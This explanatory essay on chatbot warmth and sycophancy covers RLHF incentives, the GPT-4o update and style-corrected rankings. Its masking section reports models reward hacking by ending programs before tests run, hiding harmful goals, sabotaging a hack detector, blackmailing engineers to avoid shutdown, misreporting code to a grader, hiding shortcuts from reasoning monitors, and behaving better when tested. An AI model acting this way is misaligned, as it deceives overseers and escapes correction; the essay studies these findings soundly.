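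The five models in the Nature study are about two years old, and newer ones may handle the conflict between warmth and accuracy differently. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It changed only the system prompt, so its results don't show what warmth training would do to these models.

In each conversation, an AI system plays a user who sends five messages and keeps pressing for a particular answer. For example, the user might be worried about a performance review and want help justifying manipulated test data. An AI judge scores sycophancy separately from whether the model recognises and respects what the user has shared about their feelings and situation. A model can therefore pass both tests by being kind about the worry and refusing to justify the manipulation.

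With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed. Most models rarely seemed cold. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic and the most dismissive of users' feelings, failing 26% of the conversations that tested for dismissiveness.

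The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but they also became more dismissive:

| Model | Sycophantic, ordinary prompt | Sycophantic, accuracy prompt | Dismissive, ordinary prompt | Dismissive, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

A longer prompt that asked for both firmness about facts and proportionate warmth did better overall. It lowered sycophancy to 24.9% in Gemini and 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra without making either more dismissive than before. Two other models showed the same pattern. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote this prompt to match their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, it shows that recent models can be warm and keep much of the accuracy when their instructions ask for both. A chatbot with such a prompt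 could tell the dog's owner that she was right to ask and should call a vet now.

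## How user approval shapes a chatbot's manner

Ibrahim's group deliberately made models warmer by training them on friendly replies. Chatbots can also become warmer and less accurate unintentionally, because developers train them on people's ratings and people tend to like replies that agree with them.

### From ratings to rewards

For preference training, developers need to turn raters' choices between pairs of replies into a score for any reply, including replies that nobody has rated. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each reply a score *r* and assumes that

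*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply wins 73% of the time if it is one point ahead and 88% if it is two points ahead. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give scores that fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

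Suppose raters care three times as much about accuracy as about tone, so that a correct answer is worth 3 points and a warm tone 1. They compare a warm reply that calls raisins a healthy treat for dogs with a plain reply that says to ring a vet. For a rater who knows about raisins, the plain reply is 2 points ahead, so the warm one has only an 11.9% chance of winning. For a rater who doesn't know, the replies differ only in tone, and the warm one has a 73.1% chance. If one rater in five knows, the warm reply gets

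0.2 × 11.9% + 0.8 × 73.1% = 60.9%

of the votes. The reward model learns only from the votes, so it scores the wrong reply log(0.609/0.391), or 0.44 points, above the correct one. The raters had sensible priorities, but most of them couldn't apply the more important one. The correct reply would win a majority only if at least 38% of them knew about raisins.

Real raters also find tone and presentation easier to judge than facts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people compare deliberately flawed answers. The raters preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

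Training can then exaggerate the raters' preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the process, in which

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*)

and *β* sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot initially gives the wrong raisin reply 20% of the time, training with *β* = 1 raises that to 28%, and training with *β* = 5 raises it to about 70%. A chatbot that never gives the wrong reply is unaffected, because there is nothing to amplify.

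Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions in which the user states or hints at a wrong answer. For each one, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

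One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the raisin example, a penalty of 0.44 would cancel the warm reply's advantage and leave the error rate at 20%. But the training process would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a reply only implies it through framing.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, since that person is likely to share the message's misconceptions. The dog's owner, for example, would probably have approved of the raisin reply, while a randomly chosen rater might have known better.

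### What people reward in practice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. The pairs came from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of preferences collected by Anthropic. A statistical model then used these features to predict which reply raters had preferred, and was right for 71% of pairs it had not been fitted to.

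Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the strongest. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

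People can also approve of an answer because they missed its mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as right rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. Nobody had told the model to mislead people, but it received ordinary rewards for convincing them, and making errors hard to spot is one way to do that.

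In later work, the link between ratings and sycophancy looks less uniform. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Their team at Meta had an AI judge assess how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

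| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and falls mostly where agreement is appropriate. That describes two of the datasets better than the third, Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages. There, the gap was wider for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. This fits the conjecture about people rating replies to their own messages, but the datasets also differ in raters, instructions and topics. Community Alignment, for instance, recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

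Developers now often use AI judges in place of human raters, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with judges told to emphasise these values, and compared it with versions trained with judges told to play them down. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values chosen at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the risk seems to depend on how developers write the judge's instructions.

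### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots are probably most likely to side with users who ask for advice about a quarrel, though raters in preference datasets mostly judge replies to other kinds of request. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied requests for advice about quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The team includes the three researchers who developed the HumT score for human-like tone.

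The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Their main result is that models did so 49% more often than people, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%.

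These rates leave out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. The median model took an explicit side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. Among the replies that did take a side, a large majority endorsed the user.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the act in 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest behavior, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

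Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

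| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Live chat about a real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
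| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants thus gave better ratings to the advice that made them less willing to repair the relationship. They often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". A developer who trained on these ratings would reward sycophancy, and would not have discovered the problem even by asking participants separately about the chatbot's integrity.

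Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants in their pilot work often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people marking down a chatbot that criticised them, rather than from a liking for flattery. The result for preference training is much the same, since only the difference between two replies matters.

The experiment that varied tone best separates the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy. Half of the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like, independently of whose side they took. Tone had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right, their willingness to make amends, or their ratings of quality. Its only detectable effect was that siding with the user raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm. In these disputes, people rewarded agreement whether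 the reply was warm or machine-like.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

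OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, covering, for example, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the frank reply is ahead by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training now favors flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

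Thumbs data also has the two weaknesses discussed above. The rater is the person who wrote the message, and they usually rate the reply before finding out whether the advice was any good. The dog's owner might have given the raisin reply a thumbs-up at first and a thumbs-down after seeing the vet. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

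OpenAI's checks before the release mostly measured the same kind of approval. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

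By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let personality problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so the case is stronger evidence that user trials can miss sycophancy than that any one signal caused it.

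### Colder successors and a choice of personalities

OpenAI soon received the opposite complaint. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Many users found the new model cold, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, then made GPT-5 warmer. It also added preset personalities, including a terse "Robot" and a supportive "Listener", in line with its April promise to let users choose between several defaults.

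Letting users choose a chatbot's tone makes sense because people differ in what they like, but it is a poor way to decide how often the chatbot should correct them. Someone who picks a supportive personality probably still wants accurate medical advice, yet some models become less accurate when told to be warm, as the tests of warm system prompts showed. A developer offering a choice of personalities would need to test accuracy under each one.

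Chatbots can also use stored information to adapt to a user who hasn't chosen anything. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was with a different user, while long, unrelated analytical text slightly lowered it. A chatbot can therefore become more agreeable as it accumulates personal context, without further training on ratings.

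### Correcting public rankings for style

Votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, also produce a public ranking of chatbots. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to score each chatbot rather than each reply. If voters like long or heavily formatted answers, a chatbot can rise in the ranking without becoming more useful.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction. It adds terms for differences in style between the two answers, so that

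*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + …))

where *s* is a chatbot's strength, each *z* is a difference in one feature of style, and each *γ* is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which makes it proportional. An answer of 40 words against one of 20 counts as a large difference (0.33), and 520 words against 500 as a tiny one (0.02). The researchers then normalised the differences so that the effects of different features would be comparable.

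Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, a one-unit advantage in length raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. If one chatbot always has that advantage over another and wins 56% of their contests, the corrected formula rates the two as equally strong.

| Chatbot | Original rank | Rank after correction |
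|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The first version did not account for tone. In 2025 Arena added to the formula the number of emojis and each chatbot's tone, which another AI model rated from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

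This need not conflict with the finding that people slightly prefer replies that sound less human-like, since cheerfulness and human-likeness are different qualities and neither comparison held the content of the replies fixed. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

A correction can account only for features that someone has measured. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival ranking, names tone as an influence on votes but corrects only for length, formatting and loading time. Arena corrects for more features, but not for agreeing with the user or sounding sure. A calm, short reply that confirms a user's mistake would gain votes for agreeing, and neither correction would remove that advantage.

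The correction can also remove too much. Longer answers sometimes explain more, and an encouraging tone may be part of a good answer to a nervous student. When style and quality rise together, the formula attributes the votes to style, and only experiments that change one at a time could separate their effects. Style may also matter more in some tasks than in others. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this is why Arena went back to the uncorrected formula for its ranking of search tools in August 2025.

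Rankings matter for a chatbot's manner because developers compete for position. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that first appeared on Arena differed from the one Meta released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued more generally that private testing and unequal access to Arena's data allow companies to fit their models to its voters' preferences.

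Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows a developer to test several unreleased variants anonymously and receive conversation data to improve them. In October 2026, Arena supplemented its published votes with an Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents at work to measure failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting that a task is complete. Users can't take those failures into account when voting if they never notice them, so a separate measure is a better remedy than another term for style.

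### The case for warmth

Some warmth can still help. In the experiment by Kadambi's group, users found a moderately warm chatbot less frustrating and more useful than a minimally warm one. More warmth than that added little or nothing, so a developer could get the benefit without the gushing style that OpenAI withdrew.

Warmth may also help people to ask for advice. OpenAI noted after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. If the replies seem cold, someone who is ashamed of a debt or afraid they have poisoned their dog may leave out important details or stop asking before they get a useful answer.

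The strongest reason to keep warmth as a goal is that a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone did not make people more convinced that they were right or less willing to apologise. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone feels hurt by a quarrel and still say that they owe an apology. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise consider it appropriate to acknowledge a user's experience, and treat only unwarranted endorsement as a failure.

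Most of the evidence that warmth benefits users still comes from how they feel minutes after a conversation. A better trial would randomly assign people to receive warm or neutral versions of the same correct advice, then check weeks later whether they had followed it, whether it had helped, and whether they had come back with their next problem. Developers could then reward warmth based on how it affects users and rely less on whether users liked it at the time.

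## Whether a pleasant manner can hide unsafe traits

*Masking* is a change that improves the impression a model makes but leaves a harmful disposition in place and makes it harder to notice. A warmer tone or any training that rewards replies people like could have this effect. Masking would be a serious problem because developers rely partly on users' and testers' impressions when deciding whether to release a model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

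### Overlooking, narrow repair and concealment

A friendly chatbot could hide a fault in at least three ways. Suppose a company uses a model to answer staff questions and keep its accounts, and the model sometimes makes up figures.

| Form of masking | What happens | Evidence needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking | An employee sees an odd figure but lets it pass because the assistant is so friendly | People miss the same fault more often when only the tone is warmer |
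| Narrow repair | Training stops the model making up figures in chat, but it still does so in the accounts | Tests before and after training, in settings that raters saw and in settings they didn't |
| Concealment | Training teaches the model to make up figures and say it has checked them | The fault is as common as before but signs of it are rarer, and a model trained without the same pressure shows no such change |

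The remedy depends on how the fault is hidden. If readers have overlooked it, a more careful reader can catch it in the same text. If a repair fixed it only in some settings, developers need to test the model in more of them. If the model conceals it, both approaches may fail, and developers may need evidence from the model's activations, such as changes along trait directions.

Training that fixes only part of a model's behavior can produce excellent ratings even if no one makes a mistake. In the invented example below, 90% of the work raters see is chat and 10% is agent work, and training improves only the chats.

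| Setting | Rating before (1 to 7) | Rating after | Harmful actions before | Harmful actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (90%) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8% | 1% |
| Agent work (10%) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20% | 20% |
| Weighted average | 4.9 | 5.8 | 9.2% | 2.9% |

Both averages improve a lot, yet the model still does harm in 20% of agent tasks. If customers later use it equally for chat and agent work, its overall rate of harm will be (1% + 20%)/2 = 10.5%, which is higher than the rate raters found before training. Liu's group found that real models' behaviour also varies between settings.

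### A model that learned to cheat

The best evidence of narrow repair comes from an Anthropic experiment reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025). The models studied had learned *reward hacking*, getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a training system might count a programming task as solved if the test program ends without reporting an error. A model can then pass by adding a line that ends the program before any test runs.

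The researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They told it about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it further on invented documents. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to cheating. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

The model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned about how to appear well-intentioned while hiding harmful aims. In one example, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful to people.

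In another test, the model worked as a coding agent and had to help build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage this work in 12% of attempts, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as a baseline.

The researchers then gave the model preference training on ordinary chat prompts, much as developers do to make an assistant helpful and harmless. Afterward, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. Someone who only talked to the model would have been wrong to conclude from its improved conversation that it was safe to let it edit code.

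Three remedies worked:

- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that never learned to reward hack did not develop the wider misbehaviour.
- **Broader preference training.** Adding more varied prompts, including some that resembled agent work, extended the improvement beyond chat.
- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, a line in the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour on other tests was 75% to 90% lower.

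If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases without inoculation prompting, a reduction of that size would leave 2% to 5%. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour when it cheats against its developers' wishes, and is less likely to make that association when cheating is allowed.

The experiment shows that training can fix a model's behavior in some situations but not others. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work. Broader training succeeded, which suggests that preference training isn't inherently superficial. The narrower training failed in agent tasks largely because its examples didn't cover them.

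Anthropic found a similar gap in models it had already released. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Almost all the training meant to make these models harmless consisted of conversations without tools. This was enough for earlier models because people mostly used them for chat, but it did not prepare Claude 4 models for work as agents.

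Newer models still misbehave when acting as agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These cases are a reason to test models' agent work separately from chat, but they don't show that chat training had hidden the faults.

### A penalty that removed the evidence

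Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. The model could therefore improve its score by not mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, even if it still took the shortcut.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

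These figures measure different things. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would therefore still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, and the 61% drop probably means that it discussed many of them more briefly.

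Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the frequency of words related to cheating stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop, but the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

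The case is only an analogy for training a model to be warm. The penalty applied to signs of cheating in the reasoning, whereas training for warmth rewards a friendly tone in the reply. A model can become friendlier without any incentive to hide what it has done. The two would be more alike if raters disliked hearing about failures. For example, an assistant might write, "I couldn't open two of the files, so these totals are incomplete." If raters prefer a cheerful reply that doesn't mention the missing files, and can't tell that the totals are incomplete, training will favour replies that leave out the problem.

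Rewarding or penalising a model's reply may also change its reasoning. In small artificial tasks, the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalised a model for saying in its reply that it had cheated. The model then stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning as well. These early results suggest that a developer who trains only on visible replies can't assume the reasoning will remain independent evidence.

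A model's ability to control what appears in its reasoning may also go unnoticed. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of this ability. The test did not exist when Google released the model.

Some models may not need to write down the relevant reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now gives more attention to monitoring activations.

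### Good behaviour that carries over

Training can also improve behaviour in situations very different from its examples. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with three *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training set sizes in the table are in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

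| Added training | Size | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI declining and explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the strongest evidence that chat training affects more than chat. In the advice examples, the model only discusses a dilemma the user faces, whereas in the tests it faces the dilemma itself and can act with tools. Yet training on the advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios resembling the tests.

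The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then revised it to match its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Training on the unrevised drafts left the rate of unethical choices at 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, although few of them resembled the tests. In one experiment, it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also improved results in the honeypots, even though the model never needed the tools.

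Training on scenarios close to the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Such narrow training can mislead professional testers as well as users, because developers learn much less from a test once they have trained a model on it.

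Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide further evidence that improvements can carry over to new settings. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public tests, so the results are weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to measure.

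Lindsey was less optimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was giving an informed judgement about Anthropic's work, not reporting the result of a single experiment.

Both accounts can be true. Kutasov and colleagues showed, mostly in experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, that carefully chosen training can carry over. Their results don't show that typical training also carries over, or that their methods will work as well on newer models. They also acknowledge that Claude might act harmfully in situations their tests don't cover, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

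The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests that they hadn't fully adopted the new character. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model may describe the intended character accurately without fully sharing it.

This evidence gives little reason to expect that training a model on friendly wording will improve its intentions. Warm rewrites of ordinary replies show a model how a kind assistant sounds, but they rarely explain why it should protect a user's interests when the user doesn't welcome it. They resemble the examples that showed good behaviour without giving reasons, which lowered unethical choices only from 22% to 15%. Warm advice that explains why honesty matters might generalise better than warm rewrites, but no one has yet compared the two.

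### Whether people can spot an unsafe model

A few studies have tested whether people can detect deception by questioning a model. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an online detective game in Italian. Players questioned two AI agents about an incident such as a hacked email account. They knew that one agent was allowed to deceive them and the other was instructed to tell the truth, and at the end they chose which one to shut off.

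Players identified the deceptive agent in 56.6% of 415 completed games, or about 235, compared with about 208 expected from guessing. If the games were independent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so players probably did slightly better than chance.

The deceptive agent tended to give shorter, less helpful and more hesitant answers, and a simple rule based on the text identified it 75.6% of the time. Players seem to have ignored how helpful each agent was, which was the most useful clue. They also asked only four or five questions per game on average, although they could ask each agent up to four.

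The task was in some ways easier than real life, because players could compare two agents and knew that exactly one might deceive them. But the researchers had told that agent it could deceive, so the game doesn't show how well people would detect a harmful disposition that came from training. The game also didn't vary warmth, and a friendly, forthcoming deceiver would lack the signs that the simple rule relied on.

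In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models used for preference training, and to hide this aim. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that even experts may struggle to find a hidden aim through conversation alone.

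A model's account of its own work can mislead experienced readers too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice describes checking programming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had reported using numbers slightly different from those in its code, which hid a real difference in what the code did.

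The same post reports a test of whether the model cheated less when it knew it was being tested. In one programming task, adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its results as very tentative, and they don't show why Fable 5.2 changed its behaviour. But if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, test results will make it look safer than it is.

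### How far the evidence applies to warmth

Of the three forms of masking, researchers have demonstrated only narrow repair, in which an existing fault survives in some settings, after the kind of training that makes chatbots pleasant to talk to. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues used general preference training, not training specifically for warmth. The closest result for warmth is that models trained on friendly replies made more mistakes in conversation while mostly passing standard tests. In that case, the training seems to have added a new fault that the tests missed.

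It is reasonable to infer that warmth leads people to overlook unsafe traits. Friendly wording made people more likely to accept wrong answers in the experiment by Yazan's group, and people find deceptive agents hard to identify even when looking for them. But warmth may also put some people on their guard, as it did a few of Yazan's participants.

Google's training run shows that pressure on a model's written reasoning can make shortcuts less visible without making them less common. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether training a model for warmth makes it less likely to admit to harmful behaviour it still engages in.

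One experiment could test all three. Researchers would start with one model that has a known fault, such as falsely reporting that it has completed a task, and one that doesn't. They would train one copy of each on warm replies and another on neutral replies with the same content. They would then measure how often each copy showed the fault and how often it admitted to it, in both chat and agent work. If warm training reduced the fault in chat but not in agent work, and neutral training reduced it in neither, warmth would have caused a narrow repair. If the fault stayed equally common but the warm copy admitted to it less often, that would be evidence of concealment.

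To test for overlooking, people would talk with an assistant whose replies had the same content in a warm or a neutral style. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers a useful way to measure their trust. Its participants had five conversations with an assistant and were randomly assigned to one of three levels of helpfulness. In the final conversation, the assistant argued against the participant's initial answer. The study compares how often people switched with the rate expected by chance, which it defines as

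(1 − *c*)/2

where *c* is the participant's confidence in the initial answer, from 0 to 1. For people who are 80% confident, the expected rate is 10%. If 30% of them switch, the assistant has persuaded about 20 percentage points more than chance would explain.

The important comparison would be between the sound and faulty models within each style. Suppose that when both models are neutral, people follow the sound one 60% of the time and the faulty one 30%. If the figures are 70% and 40% when both are warm, warmth has made people more trusting in general, but they distinguish between the two models as well as before. If the warm figures are 70% and 65%, warmth has hidden most of the difference.
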